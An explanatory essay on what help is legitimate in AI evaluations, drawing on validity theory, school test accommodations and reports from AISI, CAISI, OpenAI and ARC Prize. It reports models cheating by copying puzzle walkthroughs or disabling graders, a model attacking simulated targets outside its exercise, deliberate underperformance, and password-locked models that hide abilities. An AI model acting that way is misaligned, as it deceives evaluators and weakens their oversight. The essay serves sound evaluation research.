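# Legitimate and illegitimate help in evaluating AI systems

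## What counts as help in an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Nearly all evaluations rely on some kind of help. The system gets tools and carefully worded instructions, testers use other AI models to mark the answers, and outside testers depend on the company that built the system for access to it. Some of this help makes results more accurate, but some makes them worthless.

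Evaluators test AI models' hacking skills with puzzles from capture-the-flag competitions, in which human hackers attack deliberately vulnerable software to find a secret string, the "flag". In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025), staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) accept that a model may consult software documentation, a "cheat sheet" of commands, or FactorDB, a public database of factorised numbers that is useful in codebreaking, but not a walkthrough of the puzzle it is solving. Many walkthroughs are easy to find because, as CAISI explains, competitors and organisers post them after a competition.

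A model can use an internet connection to look up either a manual or a walkthrough. It still has to solve the puzzle after reading a manual, but it can simply copy the flag from a walkthrough. Working hackers can also consult manuals, but they have no walkthrough for a system that nobody has broken into yet.

It can be hard to decide at the first attempt which kinds of help to allow. On CVE-Bench, a benchmark that asks models to exploit a known flaw in real software, CAISI at first forbade models to look up further details of the flaw. It later changed the rule to let them download the software's source code, since human researchers would often do the same, but still banned published analyses and ready-made attack code.

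### The parts of an evaluation

CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which introduces a draft US guideline, divides benchmark evaluation into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. A finer division is useful here because help can enter at almost any point.

An evaluation starts from a claim, the statement about the AI system that people will use the result to support. For example, evaluators might use the result that a model solved half the puzzles in a test to support the claim that it can find and exploit software flaws without human guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by NAAIMES, an international network whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, advises evaluators to define precisely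 what they want to measure before they run anything, because that definition limits what they can later claim. Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports the claim. It can fail because the test measures the wrong thing, as when a model passes a hacking test by being good at web search, or because performance in the test does not carry over to the real world.

A task is a single problem with defined inputs and a criterion for success, and a benchmark is a standard set of tasks. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls each attempt at a task a trial. Evaluators run several trials because a model's output varies, and the result depends on how they count them. Over three trials, a system that succeeds on 75% of its attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding every time and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.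 Extra attempts are therefore a form of help, suitable for showing that a system can ever do something but misleading as evidence that it does so reliably.

The tested system is the AI model together with any software around it whose abilities or behaviour the evaluation measures. In many current tests it is an agent, meaning a model that works in a loop: it uses a tool, reads what comes back and chooses its next step. The software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory during the test is the harness. Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model working together, so a better harness can raise a score while the model stays the same. (Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate machinery that runs the tasks, records the steps and adds up the grades.)

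Each trial produces a transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did. A full transcript includes the model's messages, its commands, the replies to those commands and any written reasoning the evaluator can access. The evaluator still needs to check the transcript against the state of the world. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may say at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

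Scoring assigns the trial a grade. Ordinary program code can do this by checking whether a string matches or whether a repaired program passes its tests. Code is fast and cheap, but it can reject a correct answer that arrives in an unexpected form. Human experts handle such cases better but cost far more. Evaluators increasingly use an AI judge instead, which is an AI model that scores or labels the output or transcript of another. AI judges can handle open-ended answers, but their verdicts on the same answer may vary, and NAAIMES advises evaluators to check them against human judgements on a representative sample. NAAIMES also warns that evaluators who have decided to automate grading may drift towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily.

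The last step is the report, in which the evaluator publishes the result and the conditions that produced it. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record the model version, the company serving the model, the prompts and settings they tried and discarded, and whether the model's protections were on. Without these details, a reader cannot tell how much help contributed to the result.

### Capability, propensity and safeguard tests

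A capability test measures what a system can do, a propensity test measures what it tends to do, and a safeguard test measures what its protections stop. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that developers use to prevent people from getting harmful information or actions out of a system. Examples include blocking dangerous requests with filters and training a model to refuse them.

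For a model capable of hacking, one test measures whether it could break into a company's server, another whether it would do so unprompted while working on something else, and the third whether a criminal's request to do so would be blocked.

How a model tends to behave and how much damage it can do are separate questions. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from a Washington think tank, gives the example of a model that is dangerous because it obediently helps a malicious user. Another model may break rules while trying to be useful but have little power to do damage. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also separates the two. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code has developers consider a model's propensities, such as a tendency to make things up, as well as its capabilities.

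What counts as proper help depends on the kind of test. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes "maximal capability" tests that take place before protections are added to the model. In these tests, evaluators may use every available tool, including further training, to find the upper limit of what the model could do. The Forum adds that the help should match the resources of a particular kind of attacker, such as someone who has stolen the model but has little computing power, rather than an attacker with unlimited resources.

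AISI followed this approach when it set up one of its hacking evaluations. It gave the models open internet access, since a capable human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters. A safeguards-off version is a copy of a model that evaluators test without its refusals or blocking filters. AISI acknowledged that the public does not get the models in this form. Using such a version is sensible in a capability test, but in a safeguard test it would remove the safeguards being tested.

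Propensity tests require more care, because the evaluator wants to see what the system does when nobody steers it. If the evaluator tells a model to cheat and it does, that is weak evidence of its tendencies. If a model finds and copies the walkthrough from the hacking puzzle, it spoils a measurement of capability, but the copying is the finding when the evaluator is testing whether models respect the spirit of their instructions.

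### Who receives the help

Most discussion of help concerns help given to the tested system. For example, a coding model may be allowed to install the software packages it needs to repair a program. Evaluators also help by rewording unclear instructions or allowing the model more time to reason. Deliberate work to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation. Too little of it makes a system look weaker than it is. A system can also look stronger than it is if the evaluator tunes the prompts to the particular questions in the test. NAAIMES therefore recommends that evaluators split the tasks into separate sets, experimenting by hand on two to five items, tuning on roughly 70–80% of the total, and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run. NAAIMES offers these percentages as a rule of thumb, and keeping the sets separate matters more than the exact split.

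The evaluator can receive help too, whether in attacking a system, judging its answers or analyzing transcripts. A 2023 US executive order quoted by the Frontier Model Forum describes red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system. Human experts often do this by playing someone with bad intentions. Automated red-teaming uses AI to search for flaws. For example, a model might write a thousand rewordings of a forbidden request to see whether any of them gets an answer. The evaluator may also have an AI model grade essay-length answers against a written rubric, or read through transcripts that no human team has time to finish.

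CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes an analyst's tool of this sort. Several AI reviewers each receive the transcript, a rubric with examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and information about the intended solution. Each reviewer returns a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages, and the tool combines the scores. When people use this output to decide what to read and what to believe, they are practising AI-assisted oversight, which means people checking AI work with the help of AI. CAISI found that the reviewers became more reliable when given puzzle write-ups, which are proper help for a reviewer but improper help for the tested system, because they would ruin the test.

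Some evaluations also include people as a comparison. In an uplift trial, researchers compare people who have AI help with people who do not, to measure how much the AI adds. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a biology study in which one group has an advanced model, the other has only web search, and both attempt steps of a laboratory protocol. Web search is also help, but it is legitimate here because the claim is about what AI adds to the tools people already have. If someone in the search-only group secretly uses a chatbot and it helps them, the gap between the groups shrinks and the AI looks less helpful than it is. Secret chatbot use can also distort a comparison between a model's benchmark score and the score of human experts who were supposed to work unaided.

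An outside evaluator, an organisation that tests a system it did not develop, needs another kind of help, which may include an account with the filters off, more computing time than it can afford, or a view of the model's written reasoning. Only the developer can grant some of these. AISI can disable developers' filters because it is, in its own description, a trusted testing partner. But AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* leaves OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of an analysis of how models reason about cheating, because AISI did not have full access to their reasoning. Depending on the developer need not bias a result, but it lets the developer influence which questions an outsider can answer. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to staff and internal systems, so it can see more but is probably more dependent.

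### Help given openly, taken without permission or left unreported

Help that an evaluator gives openly should suit the claim the test is meant to support. An internet connection may be right for a test of what an attacker could achieve but wrong for a test of unaided knowledge. Nobody has broken a rule in either case, so if the result misleads, the fault lies in the test's design or in the conclusion someone drew from it.

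When a tested system takes help without permission, evaluators usually call it cheating. AISI defines cheating as an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, and that pursues a goal through a shortcut the task was not meant to permit. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), tie their definition more closely to measurement. They say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the task actually works, and solves it in a way that undermines the result. Taken literally, their definition covers only successful cheating, while AISI's also covers failed attempts. Neither definition requires proof that the model meant to deceive anyone. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* (2025) explains that the validity of a measurement depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent,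 regardless of what the model understood or should have understood.

That position works well for deciding whether to trust a score, but less well for judging the model, because evaluators do not always make their intent clear. CAISI found that its earlier instructions for Cybench had never told models not to look up flags or walkthroughs. A model that looked them up still invalidated its result, even though it had not disobeyed any instruction.

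Hamin and Edelman sort cheating into two kinds. In solution contamination, the tested system reaches information during the test that improperly reveals the answer, as with the walkthrough. Exposure to the answers in training data is a separate problem. In grader gaming, the system satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might disable the check that exposes a bug instead of fixing the bug. Grader gaming does not require outside information, but it often depends on help that the evaluator gave for good reasons. A model that can run code, for instance, has many more ways to interfere with its own test.

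Proper help can still mislead readers if it goes unreported. Suppose two laboratories run the same benchmark, one with internet access and one without, and publish only the scores. Each test may be fair, but a reader comparing the scores will attribute to the model a difference that may have come from internet access. In a similar case, CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software, with internet access while other evaluators ran it offline. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly state a preferred setting, and CAISI learned of the difference only by reading transcripts that the other evaluators had posted.

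## Theory: matching the help to the claim

The manual and the walkthrough suggest that help is legitimate when the claim presupposes it, and illegitimate when it supplies what the test was meant to measure. Suppose evaluators want to claim that a model could break into a server with the resources of an ordinary hacker. That claim assumes a computer, manuals and an internet connection, so the evaluators should provide them. A walkthrough would be illegitimate because the claim does not assume that somebody else has already solved the problem, and solving it is what the evaluators want to measure.

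### Where the rule comes from

The rule follows from validity theory, which deals with what a score on an educational or psychological test can show. Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. A vocabulary test may support a conclusion about someone's vocabulary but not one about their intelligence. By the same reasoning, whether a form of help is legitimate depends on the claim the score is meant to support.

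Michael Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this idea into a procedure. The tester writes out every inference and assumption that leads from the test answers to the claim, then checks whether each one is plausible. For a hacking test, the argument might be that the model produced the flag, so it solved the puzzle; it solved these puzzles, so it could solve others like them; and it could solve such puzzles, so it could break into real systems. Giving the model a walkthrough invalidates the first inference, tuning the prompts to these particular puzzles invalidates the second, and using a harness that no real attacker could build invalidates the third. In Kane's account, more ambitious claims need more support, so a claim about real break-ins is harder to defend than a claim about puzzles.

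The construct is the ability or trait that a test is meant to measure. Messick describes two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. These reasons can lower scores, as when poor readers get low marks on a history test because it is written in difficult prose, or raise them, as when some people taking a reading test already know the passage well.

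Each threat corresponds to a mistake in giving or withholding help. If a coding model fails because the test machine lacks a standard software package, the difficulty is irrelevant to the ability being tested, and installing the package makes the score more accurate. If the model reads a walkthrough, the task becomes easier for an irrelevant reason. If evaluators withhold all tools when their claim is about what the model could do with tools, they underrepresent the construct, because choosing and using tools is part of the ability.

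Only the claim determines what belongs to the construct. Messick points out that heavy reading demands spoil a test of subject knowledge, but not a test that predicts success in a job that needs both knowledge and reading. Similarly, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that a trial may show that people's scores rose when they worked with AI, but if the measure is poor, the trial cannot show that the people themselves became more capable.

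AI evaluators often don't define clearly what they are measuring. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition. Slightly under half had no reported argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to. When the definition is missing or contested, nobody can say which help is proper until someone decides what the score is for.

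### Accommodation and modification

Schools have long faced a version of this problem with pupils who have disabilities. Test designers distinguish an accommodation, which removes an irrelevant obstacle, from a modification, which changes what the test measures. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, quote the US professional standards for testing, which describe accommodations as "adjustments that do not alter the assessed construct". Under those standards, scores from accommodated tests should be comparable enough to ordinary scores that testers can combine them.

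Lovett (2023), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, explains the distinction through two kinds of skill. Target skills are what the test is designed to measure, and access skills are what a person needs to take it. In an exam on the statistics of testing, calculating a standard error is a target skill, while seeing the page and filling in the answer sheet with a pencil are access skills. Accommodations should make up only for missing access skills. A school can have someone read a history exam aloud to a student who cannot see it, because the exam does not test eyesight.

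Reading the test aloud to pupils is much more doubtful when the test measures reading. Education Week's *Report Roundup* (2010) describes a study in which Jennifer Randall and George Engelhard found that this may be a valid accommodation for younger pupils with disabilities but an unfair advantage for older ones. Extra time raises the same difficulty whenever speed might be part of the skill being tested. For a certification exam in a health profession, Lovett suggests asking subject experts and the people who use the scores whether speed matters.

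Testers can also look for evidence in the scores. In 1994 S. E. Phillips proposed asking whether people without disabilities would benefit from the same help. If they would, that suggests the help does more than remove an obstacle. Rodriguez and Thurlow describe how researchers later relaxed this criterion. They first expected a proper accommodation to raise only the scores of people with disabilities, but now accept that everyone may gain a little as long as people with disabilities gain more. This is called the interaction hypothesis. *Fairness and Test Adaptations for Students With Functional Impairments* likewise recommends classifying help by evidence of reliability and validity rather than by whether testers changed the test itself or only the conditions in which it was given.

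Lovett concedes that testers often do not know whether an accommodated score is comparable with an ordinary one. Rodriguez and Thurlow report that the share of US students with disabilities who receive accommodations in state tests ranges from 0.7% to 89.9%, depending on the state, grade and subject. Differences between the students probably do not explain all of this variation.

The distinction applies fairly well to AI. A model's access skills include using the test's tools and returning its answer in a format that the scoring program accepts. Repairing a broken tool is an accommodation, but pointing out the faulty line of code modifies a test of whether the model can find faults. A refusal is an irrelevant obstacle in a test of what a model can do, but evaluators are measuring it when they test the model's safeguards. Rodriguez and Thurlow accept that newcomers may practise an unfamiliar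 question format, but say that practising on the live questions invalidates the conclusions. AI evaluators follow the same principle when they tune a harness on one set of tasks and keep another set unseen.

### Where the analogy fails

An examiner tests pupils as they are, but AI evaluators can retrain the model. They may have good reason to do so, because a thief who stole the model could retrain it too. Such retraining is like months of coaching in the target skill, which nobody would call an accommodation. It is also harder to say what is being tested. A calculator is clearly not part of the pupil, but many AI products include a harness, and the claim may be about the whole product.

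Phillips's check is also much weaker for AI models. If a better harness raises every model's score, the reason may be that they all lacked a working browser. There is no obvious group of models "without disabilities" to compare them with.

Testers also rely on what they know about how people differ when they design a test. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) warns that a test with high construct validity for humans may lack validity for AI systems. For instance, few people could memorise every past paper for a professional exam, but a model may have seen many of them in training. Evaluators therefore cannot just borrow the list of target and access skills from the human version of a test.

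Finally, schools owe their pupils accommodations, which United States law requires, while evaluators help a model only to make the result more accurate. If a claim is about real use, evaluators should leave in place any obstacle that will be present there.

### An upper bound on danger

Developers often want to claim that a model is not capable enough to do serious harm. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, gives the fullest account of the help that this claim requires. It treats a capability evaluation as a way to put an upper bound on the model's score on some measure of risk in a particular setting.

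The evaluators first choose a measure, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a program) that a model inserts into a company's code each month. They then build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one, get the model's best performance on it, and use the result to estimate a limit for the real setting.

The argument relies on a red team standing in for the criminals who might misuse a model, because evaluators cannot recruit the criminals themselves. If the red team is at least as capable as the criminals and still cannot get dangerous performance out of the model, the criminals should fail too. In Redwood's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might try, but it does not have more than the whole community of programmers who would work on an openly released model. Those programmers' methods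 also keep improving.

Redwood deals with this by limiting the claim to fixed conditions and repeating the tests as methods improve. That works while the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can respond to a bad result. Once anyone can download the model, the developer cannot withdraw it if a later test goes badly.

A model may also perform worse in the test than in use, for reasons ranging from trained habits to deliberate underperformance. Evaluators therefore prompt or train a version of the model to do its best, and use that version as a proxy for the deployed model. Redwood calls whether this works "a messy empirical question" and allows for a safety margin.

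The claim is that R ≤ T + m, where T is the score that the evaluators reach with their help, R is the highest score that real attackers could reach with theirs, and m is the safety margin. Without a margin, the claim holds only if the evaluators' help is at least as effective as the attackers'.

Giving a model too little help is as much an error as giving it too much. Suppose a developer restricts any model that solves at least 20% of a set of hacking tasks. One model solves 12% with no tools and 30% with tools that any attacker could download. If the evaluators withhold the tools, the developer releases a dangerous model without restrictions. A weaker model solves 8% with the same tools, but 35% when the evaluators also point out the faulty code. The 35% is still a true upper bound, but it leads the developer to restrict a fairly harmless model. If the hints lift every model above 20%, the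 test no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones.

A developer may reasonably prefer generous help because they think missing a danger is worse than restricting a model needlessly. That is a judgement about consequences, and neither the 12% nor the 35% is a good estimate of what attackers could do. A developer who wants to claim that a model *can* do something dangerous has to prefer limited help instead, because too much help would produce a false alarm, while too little would only leave the claim unproven.

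### Comparisons, ordinary use and tendencies

Evaluators who compare two models need to give them equal help, but "equal" can mean two things. To claim that model A beats model B under the same conditions, they should give both the same harness, prompts and number of attempts, though that harness may happen to suit A better. To claim that A at its best beats B at its best, they should put equal effort into tuning a harness for each.

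Given the interaction hypothesis, it is useful to run both models with and without the harness. If the harness adds ten points to each, the ranking does not depend on it, but if it adds thirty points to A and nothing to B, any resulting lead should be attributed to the combination of A and the harness. Lovett advises using standard conditions by default and departing from them only with specific evidence of need, which fits this case well. Generous help is riskier when comparing models than when estimating an upper bound, because it can push both scores close to 100% and hide a difference between the models.

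If a claim is about expected performance in use, the test should provide the help that users will have, such as the product's own harness, its usual filters and ordinary instructions. Lovett warns that accommodated scores may not carry over to situations where the accommodation is missing. If an engineer rewords every unclear request during the test, the result is a poor guide to what customers will get when nobody rewords theirs. A developer who wants an accurate forecast has no reason to prefer an overestimate to an underestimate, or the reverse.

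Claims about a model's tendency to misbehave require different limits on help. Evan Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* gives the example of training a model to set up cloud servers and use them to train other models. Such training is proper help in a test of what the model could do if it tried. It would ruin a test of whether the model tends to do this, because the evaluators would have created the behaviour they were looking for.

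Each kind of test depends on a different assumption. If evaluators do no special training, they must assume that the model is not choosing its answers to mislead them. If they train it on prepared examples, they must assume that it cannot interfere with the training. Hubinger thinks this second assumption is safe until models are well beyond human ability. Redwood is less confident and expects failures with more ordinary causes, such as too few examples. But such training helps only with claims about ability, so claims about tendency still depend on the first assumption, which is less secure. Hubinger hopes that evaluators will eventually judge tendencies by understanding a model's internal workings, but admits that nobody yet knows how to measure that understanding reliably.

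In the meantime, evaluators can give a model realistic tools, clear rules and a real opportunity to break them, without urging it to. Searching thousands of prompts for one that produces bad behaviour is fair if the claim is that such a prompt exists. It cannot show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the evaluators kept the prompts that worked. An upper bound on the model's capabilities sometimes makes the problem less urgent. In Hubinger's simplified, illustrative scheme, developers test for tendencies only if the model might be able to cause a catastrophe if it tried.

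### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Extra attempts are the easiest form of help to quantify. If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It takes 69 attempts to pass 50% and about 300 to reach 95%.

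The 63% is a fair figure for an attacker who can make 100 attempts and check each one. Someone trying to break into a server finds out at once whether an attempt worked and can stop at the first success. The claim that such a person could get in is about repeated attempts, so reporting only the 1% chance of success on a single attempt would badly understate the danger.

Failed attempts may hurt the attacker's chances, though. If each attempt also has a 2% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the campaign, the attacker's chance of getting in within 100 attempts falls to about 32%, and allowing unlimited attempts raises it only to one in three.

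The formula also requires the success rate on a single task, but benchmarks usually report an average over many. A model that averages 1% might have a 1% chance on every task. It might instead always solve one task in a hundred and never solve the others, in which case 100 attempts at each task would still solve only 1% of them. If it has a 2% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, the average is again 1%, but 100 attempts at each task would solve about 43% of them. Evaluators who want the success rate over many attempts should therefore repeat each task rather than extrapolate from the average.

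The 1% is the relevant figure for a system that gets only one chance. A company that lets an agent change its live customer database needs the change to be right the first time. Knowing that one of a hundred copies would probably have got it right doesn't help the company.

A hidden grader can make the 63% misleading in a less obvious way. Suppose the evaluators collect 100 answers to a difficult research question, compare them with a secret answer key and count the task as solved if any answer matches. If only one was correct, a user who had the same 100 answers but no key would have a 1% chance of picking it at random. The evaluators used the key to recognise the correct answer, which may be the hardest part of the task.

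Many real users can check answers, but only imperfectly. Suppose a user's check accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. If 1% of the system's answers are right, the first answer to pass is right only about 17% of the time, because wrong answers are so much more common. Evaluators can avoid this problem by making the system choose one answer before they grade it, or by giving it only the checks that a user would have.

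### Hard cases

Realistic internet access seems to be help that the claim presupposes, since real attackers have it, but the walkthroughs it makes available can give an unrealistic clue. Messick saw the same danger in lifelike simulations of real-world tasks, where people rely on clues from the context that may or may not belong to the construct being measured. Evaluators can keep internet access but block the walkthroughs, or they can write new puzzles.

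Published attack code is harder to classify. CAISI banned it on CVE-Bench, which makes sense if the claim is that a model can devise an attack itself. But criminals copy published code, and many organisations are slow to repair known flaws. If the claim is about the damage a criminal could do to such an organisation with the model's help, finding and adapting the code is part of the ability being measured, and the ban makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

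Unclear instructions raise a similar dispute. An evaluator who rewrites them may be removing an irrelevant obstacle or doing part of the job being tested, since much of a programmer's work is figuring out what a client wants. Messick described a similar disagreement in mathematics teaching over whether skill in communicating mathematical ideas is part of mathematical ability. The rule cannot settle such disputes, because people who want to make different claims rightly prefer different tests.

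A developer can abuse this by changing the claim after the test. If a model copied a walkthrough, its developer can say the test was really about finding information online, which would make the help proper. Some changes are harmless. For example, "The model obtained the flag with internet access" is true and claims less than before. But a claim that the model is good at online research is new, and it needs tasks chosen to represent online research and some evidence that they do. On Kane's approach, the developer would have to set out and check a new argument, and could not rely on the support for the old one.

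The copying is evidence about the model's tendencies, but it shows only that the model will copy in at least one situation, not how often it does so, especially if the evaluators noticed it only because the score looked odd. Evaluators can protect themselves by writing down the claim and the permitted help before they run the test. If they later find that they allowed too much or too little help, they can change the rule and rerun every model under the new one.

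## Experiments on help given to the tested system

Evaluators can measure how much a form of help matters by running the same model with and without it. Rewording an instruction can make a fairly common behaviour rare, and changing how a harness stores the model's memory can raise a middling score to nearly perfect. Such changes can also alter which claim the result supports.

### Instructions and worked examples

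Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested whether the model would stay within its instructions during difficult simulated hacking exercises. Earlier attempts at the exercises had failed, and the model seemed to have internet access that nobody had meant to give it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was out of bounds. When AISI ruled out the internet more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%).

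The vaguer instructions are suited to testing how the model behaves when users leave something out, as they often do, and the explicit ones to testing whether it obeys a clear limit. Clearer wording usually just removes an obstacle in a capability test, but here AISI was studying the ambiguity as part of the experiment.

Worked examples explain a task and also give the model something to learn from. In one biology test, OpenAI asked Astra to predict how 411 small changes to a human protein affect its function, and gave it the laboratory results for about half of them. Astra scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below OpenAI's provisional threshold of 0.60. A high score would have shown that the model can generalise from data, which is a weaker ability than predicting the results from general knowledge. But the examples make a low score more informative. OpenAI argues that the task is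 easier than open-ended protein design, so a model that does poorly on it probably has limited ability there too.

### Memory and tools

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, turn-based puzzle games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with human testers. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra's best scores were 62.7% on its Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness.

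The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. Under the Standard harness, the model carries its thinking from one move to the next only through the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation grows too long, the adapter uses compaction, which replaces the history with a summary.

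ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

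The effect of one kind of help therefore depends on another, since extra reasoning makes a large difference under the Standard harness and almost none under the adapter. The adapter's best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

OpenAI had already argued for the adapter's features in July 2026, about five weeks before it released Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the benchmark's public games. Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with two settings enabled, retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to figure out the game again each time. The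 harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and both ChatGPT and its coding product Codex work that way, so the official harness tested Sol under a handicap that customers do not face.

ARC Prize treats Standard results as directly comparable because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. An adapter uses features that one company designed for its own model, so a ranking based on adapters would compare the companies' engineering as well as their models. ARC Prize also thinks that an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system able to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games with the minimal interface.

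In Lovett's terms, the dispute is about whether deciding what to write down is a target skill or an access skill. ARC Prize leaves that decision to the model, while OpenAI regards the lost reasoning as a defect in the equipment. For a claim about what customers can get from the product, OpenAI is right and 99.9% is the better figure. OpenAI benefits from the higher number, but ARC Prize also found a large effect when it ran the Astra tests itself.

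The Standard harness is the better choice for ranking models, although it may be harder on models whose training relied on retained reasoning. It is less clear which harness suits a comparison with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize used an adapter run for its comparison with human efficiency. In that run, Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

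The worst mistake is to compare scores across the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result with clear labels.

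Tools raise a similar problem. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. Astra built new software for each game, including a program for solving mazes. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together. Giving people the same tools would make the comparison fairer, but the test would then measure programming as well as puzzle-solving.

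### Larger budgets

Evaluators usually limit how long a model may work by setting a budget in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. As AISI's *More compute, more capability* notes, a single score doesn't show what budget was used. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured the budget's effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* by testing up to 12 models on seven benchmarks covering software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. According to The Decoder's report on this AISI research, larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25 percent, and newer models benefited more than older ones. A low budget can therefore make progress look slower than it is, even when it is the same for every model.

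AISI's hacking test Zero Energy shows how much a token cap could matter. It simulates a company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of Astra, succeeded in every completed run, with a median of 73.1 million tokens and 15.4 hours. A cap of 50 million tokens would have stopped at least half of those runs early. The median cost was only $168, which many criminals could afford, so a cap that low would be hard to justify if the claim were about what attackers could do.

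Large token budgets are expensive when evaluators need many runs. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* used five runs on each of 107 tasks in its full evaluation, with up to 50 million tokens per run, or as many as 27 billion in total. The paper found that statistical estimates from 20 runs, each stopped at one million tokens, were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But it also found that new models solve new tasks that are hard to predict, so short runs cannot fully replace long ones. Lengthening a run and adding separate runs also had different effects, so evaluators cannot replace one long run with many short ones, or calculate from repeated attempts what a longer attempt would achieve.

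METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI abilities, has published a sensible rule for reporting scores. If extra spending barely changes the score, the raw score at some reasonable budget is enough. If the score keeps rising, the measure needs to account for spending. Evaluators could do this by publishing success rates at several budgets, so readers could pick the one that fits their claim.

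### Fine-tuning and hidden abilities

Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. Unlike a new tool or a larger budget, it changes the model itself. If a model succeeds only after fine-tuning, the training may have brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one.

Researchers can test how well help brings out a model's abilities by hiding an ability on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. The researchers then tried to bring out those abilities without the password. They could measure how much they had recovered because they knew what each model could do when unlocked. Suppose a locked model solves 20% of problems without the password and 80% with it. If fine-tuning raises its score without the password to 65%, it has recovered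 45 of the 60 missing percentage points, or three quarters of the hidden ability.

The researchers compared two kinds of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, they showed the model good answers to imitate. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover the locked abilities, even when they all came from one restricted area. The training is therefore unlikely to have taught the missing skill, since a few examples from one area could hardly have taught the model what it then did in others.

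The second method was reinforcement learning, in which researchers grade the model's own answers and reward the good ones. This often worked too, but less reliably. It is useful when people can recognise a good answer but can't write good demonstrations. However, it can only reward answers the model produces, so there is little to reinforce if the model never makes a serious attempt.

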